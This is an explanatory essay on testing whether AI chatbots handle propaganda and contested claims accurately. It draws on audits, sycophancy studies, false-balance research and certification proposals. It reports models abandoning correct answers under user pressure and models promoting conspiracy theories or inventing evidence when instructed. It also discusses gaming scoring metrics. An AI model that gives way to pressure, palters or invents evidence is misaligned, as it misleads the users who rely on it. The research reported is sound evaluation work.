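NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment by the American broadcaster and NewsGuard. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, researchers wrote one neutral question, such as whether the event happened, and one that assumed it had. They put all 30 to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all of which could search the web.

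NPR counted a response as a debunk if it opened with an accurate answer or challenged the false premise, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the six chatbots did this about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled, all six pointed out that the premise was wrong.

Some of the remaining responses were partly useful. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI added only in the sixth paragraph of its response that it could find no official confirmation.

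Chatbots failed less often than search engines in NPR's comparison, which counted only complete failures to challenge a false story. Both were judged leniently. A chatbot could pass with a late caveat. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, so it could pass with one accurate link among several false ones.

The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them, though overall they debunked most of the stories. Google's summaries usually gave a correct account, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. But Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, while Google showed one for all but three, so their summaries cover different sets of questions.

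Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, which is a good reason not to treat the failure rate as the share of all answers that are false. The sample is also too small to rank chatbots with similar scores. Each chatbot was asked 30 questions, so a score of 75 percent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and more if chatbots tend to get both questions about a story right or both wrong.

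Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also compared chatbots with search, but measured what people believed afterwards. People who researched four political issues came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and chatbots helped about as much as web search. The study covered short sessions in one country during one election.

Results were worse a year earlier. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 35 percent of tests in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, up from 18 percent a year before, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. If both figures are shares of all questions, the error rate among answered questions rose from 26 percent (18/69) to 35 percent, so about half of the apparent increase came from answering more questions. The change also varied by company. Euronews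 (2025) reported that the French company Mistral's rate was 37 percent in both years. NPR used different questions and scoring, so its result can't be used to measure how much chatbots have improved since.

### Finding a verdict that already exists

An assistant with web search can often answer questions about disputed claims by finding a fact-check. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) show how much assistants rely on fact-checks. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, American politics and local matters. They reworded each claim to make the original article harder to find, then asked each assistant about it in six ways, three as a sceptical user and three as a believer, for a total of 600 conversations per assistant.

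The researchers graded the websites that the assistants cited, mostly with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. In the table, the first two columns are average shares of the rated sources, and the other two are shares of conversations:

| Assistant | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Conversations citing a fact-checker | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
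| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 89.2% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 89.5% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 80.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 63.0% | 4% |

GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation and Perplexity only 6, so GPT-5 had more chances to include a bad one. The subject also mattered. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters tied to Russian propaganda outlets. The assistants cited sources of similar quality whether the user sounded sceptical or convinced. However, these figures measure citations, and an assistant can cite a propaganda site to refute it.

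The share of GPT-5's cited sources that were credible rose from 69.8 to 85.8 percent when it switched on its slower "thinking" mode. But GPT-5 switched the mode on itself, in only 58 of the 600 conversations, and the increase may be because better sources were available for those questions.

The Stanford account of the PolitiFact test describes a similar reliance. Summaries of PolitiFact's own articles greatly improved the models' scores. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, and search-enabled models cited PolitiFact more than any other source. Google's models rarely found relevant pages and gained less. NewsGuard rated nearly 99 percent of the cited sources as generally credible, but the mix leaned politically left, even with PolitiFact excluded. The researchers couldn't tell whether the lean came from the models, their search tools or the available reporting.

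When a claim is still in dispute, there may be no fact-check for an AI assistant to find. In an analysis published in August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published its own checks. Several chatbots gave misinformation at both stages, so publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that an assistant will find or use it.

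An AI answer can cite a good source and still make claims that the source doesn't support. Research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews were not supported by the Overviews' sources. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

### Rules, figures and evidence

Some of the questions in Full Fact's benchmark are about politically contested subjects. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team graded the answers by hand on five criteria:

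- **Factuality:** whether the claims were accurate and represented the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cited good sources and admitted uncertainty.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information was current.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stayed materially the same over time and across different wordings.
- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions were balanced and avoided spreading misinformation.

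Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive questions. The recurring mistakes were giving outdated figures as current, or presenting a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. For example, people disagree about how generous asylum support should be, but the current payment is set in the regulations. So assistants still struggle with conflicts that they could resolve by checking a date or a place, without deciding which side of a dispute is right.

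Scores fall when a question requires weighing evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that UNESCO and University College London presented in November 2026 after testing up to 33 models. The best models answered 88 to 96 percent of textbook-style climate questions correctly. When models had to decide whether evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim, the best scored 71 to 77 percent.

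In a third task, models had to say whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. They averaged 33.8 percent, and random guessing would give 33.3 percent. Climate science as a whole isn't a contested subject in the sense used here, but this task resembles the minimum wage question because the answer depends on what would happen under a different policy. A user couldn't predict the drop to near chance from a model's score on textbook questions.

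### Changes from day to day

An assistant that usually answers a question correctly can still get it wrong on a given attempt. If it is right 99 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, it has only a 37 percent chance of being right a hundred times in a row. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4 percent, so it got about one easy question in 13 wrong at least once. The test's questions all have settled answers, and there is no reason to expect models to be more consistent on disputed ones.

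Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. But an assistant's answers should change when the facts do. If a benefit payment changes on a Monday, an assistant that still gives Sunday's figure is wrong. A tester therefore has to know when the facts changed before counting a changed answer as a mistake.

Results can also vary by language. In the UNESCO and University College London tests, models averaged 88.6 percent in English but 81.4 percent in Urdu and 78.3 percent in Swahili.

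### Disagreement between models

Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, used claims that people wanted checked, whether or not anyone had settled them. Users had submitted them to Lenz, a fact-checking company that Jordanov runs, since May 2026. Five models with web search rated each claim True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8 stood in on 142 claims for which Fable gave no valid answer. On 997 claims with five usable verdicts, the largest gap between any two models was as follows:

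| Largest gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, all five agreed | 365 | 37% |
| One step, such as True and Mostly True | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps, such as True and Mixed | 123 | 12% |
| Three steps, such as True and Mostly False | 75 | 8% |
| Four steps, True and False | 34 | 3% |

Nobody had established the correct verdicts, so the study can't show which model was most accurate. But if each claim has exactly one right label, the disagreements imply a minimum number of errors. Even if the largest group of models was always right, one model was wrong on 246 claims, two were wrong on 274, and at least three were wrong on the 112 claims where no verdict had a majority. That is at least 1,130 wrong labels out of 4,985, or 23 percent. Many of these errors would be minor, because True and Mostly True can both be defensible. The 232 claims with verdicts at least two steps apart are better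 evidence of real disagreement.

Jordanov and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The version they used penalises a disagreement between True and False more than one between neighbouring verdicts. The models scored 0.77, just below the 0.80 that researchers conventionally require before relying on a set of ratings.

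The models agreed least on claims that were partly true. When at least three of the five models rated a claim True, all five did so 54 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for Mixed. This fits the poor results of automated fact-checkers on claims with conflicting evidence. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the same model can give different verdicts on the same claim, and each model judged each claim only once.

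The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76 percent of their answers. One model's confidence is therefore of little use to a user, but the lowest confidence among the five was informative. A gap of two steps or more occurred in only 3 percent of claims where every model gave at least 9, compared with 54 percent where at least one gave 6 or less. A service that consulted several models could use the lowest confidence to find disputes that it should report to the user, although the models can all be confident and make the same mistake.

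### Giving way to a user who objects

UNESCO and University College London also challenged correct answers about climate from 15 models. The researchers began with simple disagreement, then claimed expertise and finally presented fabricated evidence. According to Global Issues, every model changed some of its answers, and some eventually denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first sign of disagreement.

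Changing an answer is sometimes right, because users can be right too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore counts two kinds of change after a rebuttal. Regressive sycophancy is the share of exchanges in which a correct answer becomes wrong, and progressive sycophancy is the share in which a wrong answer becomes correct. The effect on accuracy is

change in accuracy = progressive − regressive

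Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, a user objects to every answer and proposes the opposite, and the model switches to the user's answer one time in five. It loses 18 correct answers and corrects 2 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls from 90 to 74 percent. A model that is usually right loses accuracy if it is equally willing to change right and wrong answers. Users probably object more often when the answer is wrong, which would reduce the loss.

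Challenging a model without offering a new answer seems to be the worst kind of objection. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges made models abandon correct answers but didn't fix wrong ones, and that asking again didn't fix them either. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, recommends asking a chatbot for a second attempt and says the response is usually better. His advice is compatible with the paper's findings because he tells the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, which gives it a task other than agreeing.

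Training an AI assistant to be friendlier can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warm models had an error rate 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals on plain questions, 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed emotion.

On a contested claim, this weakness would make the assistant's verdict depend on who is asking. A user who thinks California's law destroyed jobs and another who thinks it didn't could each get the assistant to agree by objecting to its answer, without offering any evidence.

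### How far fact-checkers agree

NewsGuard, PolitiFact and Full Fact supplied the correct answers for most of these tests, so the reliability of the scores depends on their verdicts. One way to check those verdicts is to compare fact-checkers with one another, but they seldom examine the same claims. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) describes 880 sentences from American presidential debates, only one of which all nine fact-checking sources chose to check. *Lost in translation* (2023) put the share of fact-checks that cover an already checked claim at 11.7 percent. The figure ranged from about 7 to 32 percent depending on how similar two claims had to be to count as the same.

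When organisations do check the same claim, they often agree. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) cites Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's 2018 study of rumours on Twitter, in which six organisations agreed on 95 to 98 percent of verdicts. Community Notes contributors agreed less. When several assessed the same post, an average of 83.1 percent agreed with the majority on whether it was misleading.

However, rumours that several fact-checkers have covered are probably clearer than most claims. *FACTors* (2025) describes a study by Chloe Lim of 1,503 fact-checks from PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Lim found that the two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale. The five AI models in Jordanov and colleagues' study disagreed on the same kind of statement, so part of the difficulty comes from the claims and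 the labels.

Experts also disagree about current news. In *NewsBench* (2026), expert evaluators judged whether claims in AI news reports were true, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.39). One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence supports "most".

An alpha of 0.39 means that the experts' agreement was 39 percent of the way from chance to perfect, not that they agreed on 39 percent of claims. For example, two people who each call 90 percent of claims true would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 89 percent, they gain 7 of the remaining 18 points, which gives an alpha of about 0.39. So raters can agree on most claims and still be unreliable on the few that somebody might call false, which are the ones that matter in a test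 of fact-checking.

More evidence doesn't necessarily make experts agree. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts each judged the same five medical claims after reading the same 50 research abstracts. Agreement stayed low even after several rounds of revising the task with the experts' help. Five claims are too few to generalise from, but the experts were in the same position as an assistant that has retrieved all the right papers, and they still disagreed too much to provide a correct answer to score it against.

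Mistakes in the answer key can hide an assistant's accuracy. Suppose that an assistant is right on a share a of true-or-false questions, the key is wrong on a share e, and the two make mistakes independently. The assistant's measured score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If an assistant is right 95 percent of the time and the fact-checkers' answer key is wrong 10 percent of the time, the assistant scores 86 percent. A perfect assistant would score 90 percent. An assistant that gave the same answers as the fact-checkers, including their mistakes, would score 100 percent, so training a model to do well on the test could teach it those mistakes.

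*NewsBench*'s senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked true and an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60 percent of cases, the AI was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One report, for example, stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. The review covered only disagreements of this kind, so it doesn't show that the AI was more accurate overall.

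### What a fair test would need

A fair test would need claims that people dispute when the assistant answers and that later evidence settles. For example, two small studies might conflict on whether a drug reduces deaths, with a much larger trial due to report in a year. Testers would record the assistant's answer and stated probability now, then score both when the trial reports. No fact-check would exist for the assistant to find, and its developer couldn't have trained it on the answer.

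The test would also need claims that turn out to be true. All 15 of NPR's stories were false, as were the claims in Vykopal and colleagues' study, and NewsGuard's analysts write in Lawfare that their monthly audits use a database of explicitly false claims. A program that denied everything would do very well on such a test. It would fail on surprising claims that turn out to be true, and so would an assistant that always sides with official sources.

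Testers should ask each question several times, in different words and languages, and then challenge the answer from each side of the dispute. An assistant that shifts towards the view of whoever is objecting is following the user, whatever its first answer was. Testers should also compare the assistant's accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as accepting the claim that most sources support, because 70 percent accuracy is unimpressive if counting sources achieves the same.

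About 500 claims would reduce the margin of error on a score of 75 percent to roughly 4 points. Jordanov and colleagues already have 997 dated claims with five recorded verdicts each, and they plan to have people label the correct ones. Waiting for new evidence on claims that are still open would take longer, but it would avoid using one set of opinions to grade another.

Waiting for trial results is also a problem because companies replace their models every few months. By the time the results come out, few people may still use the model that answered, so testers would have to keep adding claims and judge whether a developer's successive models have a good record.

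Claims that later evidence will settle may also differ from those that will stay disputed, such as the one about California's jobs. An assistant could judge medical disputes that trials later resolved very accurately and still be poor at judging whether Clemens or Dube is right.

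## Whether reporting a dispute serves the user, and who enforces the rule

An assistant that reports a dispute without settling it avoids giving a wrong verdict, but it can still leave the user worse informed. Critics object that presenting both sides can make a weak claim look strong, and that an assistant can mislead people with true statements. They also argue that users will stop reading caveats, and that somebody still has to decide which claims count as contested. Somebody would have to enforce the rule too, and the enforcer could be biased, mistaken or less knowledgeable than the assistant.

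### False balance

In 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate a man who denied that climate change is real. Read refused, because nearly all climate scientists considered the question settled. Listeners who can't assess the research themselves may reasonably take a debate as evidence that experts are divided, so even an accurate report of what both guests said could mislead them.

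In experiments reported in *When fairness is flawed* (2022), Imundo and Rapp found that reading contrarian views about climate change lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared alongside them. It made no difference whether the contrarian was an expert. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* also found that falsely balanced articles lowered these estimates, though the effect was only just statistically significant. It found no significant effect on its five other measures, which included acceptance of climate change and support for climate policies.

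False balance can affect what people intend to do as well. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly German students, a mock television discussion about a vaccine against an invented disease. After hearing a vaccine denier, people were less willing to get vaccinated. The researchers then tested three ways to limit the damage: having a scientist rebut the denier, explaining false balance to viewers beforehand, and inviting five scientists and one denier instead of three of each. The table gives the share of the variation in people's change of intention that each measure explained, after allowing for the other measures:

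| Experiment | Rebuttal | Warning about false balance | More scientists than deniers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (390 people) | 7.8% | 3.7% | Under 0.1%, not significant |
| Third (396 people) | 12.9% | 1.8% | 0.6%, not significant |

Rebuttal worked best, the warning helped a little, and there was no good evidence that outnumbering the denier helped. An assistant that lists five studies on one side and one on the other may therefore fail to show users which side the evidence supports.

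Defenders of modest commitments reply that an assistant can also report the weight of the evidence. Imundo and Rapp found that a statement about this weight undid the harm, and that people who read it after the contrarian arguments became more confident of the consensus. Northwestern University (2022), where Rapp works, describes this strategy as emphasising the broader consensus of experts. This is a good answer for vaccines and climate change, but it helps less with California's fast-food law, because there is no comparable consensus to state and the assistant would have to judge the weight of the evidence itself.

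Current models don't seem especially prone to false balance on settled science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who expressed scepticism, and none presented both sides as equal. But how firmly one of them, Llama, stated the evidence depended on the user's attitude. It asserted the consensus about three times as often when the user was sceptical. When the user expressed concern instead, the models' answers hardly changed. Models did abandon correct answers about climate in the UNESCO and University College London tests, which put them under more pressure by repeatedly challenging what they had said.

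### Deciding what is contested

When Evans and colleagues posted a summary of their paper online, a commenter objected that "it is often controversial whether a given statement is controversial". Partisans may think their opponents are arguing in bad faith, and so reject even a carefully hedged version of the opposing claim.

The commenter on Evans and colleagues' summary also argued that fact-checkers have too much freedom in interpreting statements. PolitiFact rated Donald Trump's claim that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot False, but rated Joe Biden's claim that people vaccinated against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you" Half True. A single exception refutes either claim if it is read literally, but not if it is read loosely to mean that exceptions were few. The commenter saw no good reason to read Trump's claim literally and Biden's loosely.

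Someone replied that evaluators should list the possible meanings and assess each one, and that "whatsoever" makes the strict reading of Trump's claim more likely. Suppose both statements score 0.8 for accuracy on the loose reading and 0 on the strict one. If 70 percent of listeners take Biden's claim loosely, its average score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If only 20 percent take Trump's claim loosely, its average is 0.16. Different ratings would then be fair, and evaluators could check the percentages by surveying listeners. Without a survey, they can choose percentages that favour the politician they prefer. The participants couldn't agree whether "cannot spread it" means the same as "can never spread it".

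Another reply was that critics should judge fact-checkers on their whole record and compare them with the alternatives, because any institution will get some cases wrong. Most questions people ask aren't controversial, and AI systems could improve a great deal on those alone. That is a fair defence of having evaluators, but it doesn't help with controversial questions.

An assistant can limit the harm from misclassifying a claim by describing the evidence and the disagreement instead of labelling the claim settled or contested. For example, it could tell a parent that large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism and that some people still assert one. The parent then gets the relevant facts regardless of the label. The assistant must still decide which studies and which dissenters to mention, but a small mistake there does less harm than putting the whole question in the wrong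 category.

### Too many caveats

Even accurate caveats can become useless if there are too many. Evans and colleagues compare such caveats to terms of service, which almost every customer ignores. *ConflictScore* cites research in which retrieval returned contradictory evidence for a quarter of unambiguous questions. An assistant that reported every such conflict would add a warning to a large share of its answers.

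A caveat is informative only if the assistant uses it selectively. Suppose that serious sources conflict on 25 percent of questions, and the assistant adds a caveat to 90 percent of those and to 10 percent of the questions without a conflict. An answer with a caveat then has a 75 percent chance of involving a conflict. If the assistant instead adds a caveat to 60 percent of the questions without a conflict, that chance falls to 33 percent, and users have much less reason to pay attention to caveats.

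Users may also learn to reinterpret the warnings. If answers marked "very low confidence" are right 80 percent of the time, people will start to take the phrase to mean 80 percent confidence. Some may use software that removes the warnings.

Evans and colleagues expect competition to help, because constant caveats irritate users, who will prefer systems that use them sparingly. But this also gives developers a reason to remove caveats that users need. For now, models err more often by taking a side when the evidence conflicts than by adding too many caveats.

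### Misleading people with true statements

An assistant can select true facts that point to a false conclusion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied this along with outright falsehoods. They had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed it with a model that had instructions to argue either for the theory or against it, and rated their belief again. The first three experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

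| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after it argued for the theory | Change in belief after it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

On average, the model strengthened belief in the theories about as much as it weakened it, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. But instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the increase in belief by about two thirds, and had little effect on its ability to argue against the theories.

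The instruction worked in two ways. The model didn't promote the theory in 14.8 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and people's belief in it fell by 14.4 points on average. In the other conversations, the model argued for the theory but had only 64 percent of the standard model's effect. By a rough calculation, each of these changes accounts for about half of the improvement.

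Some of the harm remained under the accuracy instruction. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points with the instruction and 11.5 points without it. The model could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A commitment to disclose conflicting evidence would address paltering more directly than an accuracy rule, but Costello and colleagues tested only the accuracy rule.

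Their results are still encouraging for rules of conduct. A short instruction greatly reduced the harm, and nobody had to give the model a list of correct answers. It worked because GPT-4o could already distinguish many accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the conspiracy theories as false, so the model usually had plenty of evidence to use against them. The instruction would probably help less with California's fast-food law, where a one-sided answer can be entirely accurate. Where the model is mistaken, following the instruction could lead it to repeat its mistake.

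A fourth experiment tested newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. When told to promote the theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16.1 to 23.2 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. These models have since been replaced, but the experiment shows that developers can build in resistance to such instructions, and that three of the four developers had not done so effectively.

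### Measuring whether models disclose conflicts

To find out whether a model keeps the commitment to disclose conflicts, a tester has to compare its answer with each page it retrieved. *ConflictScore* (June 2026) does this by splitting an answer into separate claims and labelling each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim has conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. There are two scores:

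- **ConflictScore-Count:** the share of claims that have conflicting evidence.
- **ConflictScore-Ratio:** the number of documents that contradict a claim divided by the number that either support or contradict it, averaged over all claims.

Lower scores are better. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it, so a claim that mentions both sides can get support from documents on both sides.

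Suppose an assistant has retrieved the papers by Clemens and colleagues and by Dube. If it says that California's law reduced employment, one paper supports the claim and the other contradicts it, so the claim counts as conflicting, with a ratio of 1/2. If it says that some economists find job losses and others find little effect, both papers support the claim and both scores are 0. Earlier measures of factual accuracy would often pass both sentences because they require only one supporting document.

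The researchers gave three models web pages that disagreed about 100 controversial subjects and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. The table gives the share of claims with conflicting evidence:

| Model | No instruction about conflict | Brief instruction to hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

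About half of the claims took a side that at least one page contradicted, and instructions hardly helped. All three models are fairly small, so the strongest assistants may do better.

The scoring may also exaggerate the problem. The detailed rules told models to attribute information to its source, so a model might write "Clemens and colleagues find job losses. Dube finds little effect." The program may treat these as two one-sided claims and penalise both, even though together they report the dispute fairly and meet the commitments to attribute claims and disclose conflicts.

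*ConflictScore* also treats every document as equally reliable. If one retrieved page out of ten links vaccines to autism, a model can improve its score by presenting the link as disputed. Training a model to minimise the score without first removing unreliable pages would encourage false balance.

Reports of conflicting evidence work better when they are used to make the model reconsider its answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 84.85 to 88.96 percent when it was told which of its claims had conflicting evidence and answered again. Instructions to consider the evidence carefully, without this feedback, raised accuracy only to 86.78 percent. On the questions where the program had found a conflict, the model corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. The other three models tested improved less.

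The second look can also produce a wrong answer when most of the pages are mistaken. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. After the feedback, it changed its answer because several pages that looked authoritative stated that chewing gum was illegal.

### Judging truth by what seems credible

A company that wants its model to persuade people can leave out the instruction to be accurate. Evans and colleagues therefore propose that outside bodies certify systems before release and rule on complaints afterwards. These could be private organisations that the industry sets up or bodies that enforce a law.

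One critic of this proposal argues that such bodies can only require what their judges find credible, whether or not it is true. A developer that wants to pass will train its model to make statements the judges accept, which will be true when the judges are right. But if almost everyone shares a comforting mistake, the model will repeat it, and a developer whose model contradicts it will face both a penalty and public anger.

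Penalties can also push a model towards subtler errors. Suppose a model has the same small probability, p, of making an obvious error and a subtle one. Both do the same expected harm, because fewer people believe the obvious one, but the penalty for the obvious error is four times as large. Suppose also that the developer can halve the chance of one error only by doubling the chance of the other. Initially the expected penalty is

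4p + p = 5p

Halving the chance of the obvious error and doubling the chance of the subtle one reduces it to

4(p/2) + 2p = 4p

The developer pays less, but the combined chance of a harmful error rises from 2p to 2.5p, so users suffer 25 percent more harm.

The critic also expects that models banned from making false statements would mislead people in other ways, such as by telling stories or selecting facts. Several assistants could each supply one harmless-looking part of a false conclusion without any of them breaking the rule. People might then trust certified systems more while the manipulation became harder to notice.

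The experiments by Costello and colleagues partly support this. Under the accuracy instruction, the model still misled people with mostly true claims, but its effect fell by about two thirds. So ruling out false statements can reduce the total harm, at least with a model not trained to get around the rule. A model trained for months to persuade people within the rule might do more harm.

Evans and colleagues accept that "every mechanism we can specify would make errors". Their rule does not ban unpopular truths outright, because models may still dissent cautiously, but the caveats can make people less likely to believe those truths. The critic adds that even expressing uncertainty can mislead. If a system that knows a subject well claims to have no idea about an easy question, people may infer that the question is harder than it is.

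Modest commitments reduce the gap between credibility and truth because judges can check quotations, but the gap remains when judges must decide whether a summary gives each side the right weight. The critic also suggests showing people how certified systems can mislead them, ideally through harmless demonstrations. Costello and colleagues did something similar after their first experiment. They told people that the model had misled them and used another conversation to correct the false claims. Afterward, people believed the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start.

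### Capture, fixed errors and weaker evaluators

Political interests might gain enough control over an evaluator to shape its judgements. Another commenter on Evans and colleagues' summary warned that their proposal could lead to prestigious "Ministries of Truth" that train models to follow a party line. People would trust those models more because they were certified. The commenter thought that without such standards, people might at least learn not to trust AI.

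Evans and colleagues point out that having several separate evaluators would make it harder for one group to control what counts as true, but would raise the chance that some group captures at least one evaluator. The commenter replied that most influential institutions are already captured to some degree, so the real benefit of having several is that one might escape capture.

Suppose each of three evaluators has an independent 20 percent chance of capture. The chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, but the chance that all three are is only 0.8 percent. Even if each has an 80 percent chance of capture, the chance that at least one is not captured is about 49 percent. More evaluators help if users can choose which one to trust. But if a model needs approval from all of them, a single captured evaluator can block a true statement. If a government can put pressure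 on all three at once, their failures are correlated, and much of the protection is lost.

An evaluator's honest mistake can also affect many later decisions if the evaluator relies on its earlier rulings, or uses AI systems that it has already certified as judges. The commenter who criticised PolitiFact also pointed to the pandemic, when social media platforms suppressed posts, or labelled them misleading, for contradicting health authorities that were often mistaken. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to rely on evidence more than precedent, so that they can correct such mistakes. But reversing a ruling doesn't automatically change a model that has already learned from it.

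Evaluators may also know less than the system they are judging. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could then certify how a developer trained the system instead of certifying its individual statements, or use AI systems they already trust to examine others. Both approaches depend on whether a model that learns to answer checkable questions truthfully will also be truthful about questions that nobody can check, which Evans and colleagues consider very unclear.

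Evaluators could still test for some kinds of misconduct without knowing the correct answer. They could ask many follow-up questions and check whether a system contradicts itself or keeps defending a claim after seeing evidence against it. This takes a lot of testing, because if a system states a negligent falsehood in one answer in 1,000, there is still a 5 percent chance that a sample of 3,000 answers will contain none. Software would have to do most of the testing, and someone would have to check that the software works correctly.

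### The American order on "truth-seeking" AI

The United States government already applies a rule of this kind to the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles (Federal Register, 2025). The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

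The second principle is "ideological neutrality". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), states that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

Much of this resembles the modest commitments. An assistant would meet the wording of the first principle if it reported the conflicting studies of California's wage law and expressed suitable uncertainty, but not if it gave a flat yes or no. The second principle's exception is also sensible, because a judgement the user can see does less harm than a hidden one.

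The guidance came out on December 11, 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires by default on December 11, 2027. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that agencies must put the principles into new contracts and, where possible, existing ones. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May. According to Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, companies seeking federal contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), advised vendors to review the new clauses carefully to reduce the risk of losing a contract.

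Supporters argue that a government shouldn't pay for models that put ideology before accuracy. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* cites, among other examples, a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. It says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, and presents its rules as a condition on what the government buys. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes one supporter who urged companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology".

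Critics see this as political pressure. An article on the website techyes argues that the administration is using public money to push companies into repeating Trump's talking points, probably in consumer chatbots as well as government products. A company that sells one model to everyone might well find it cheaper to change that model than to maintain a separate federal version.

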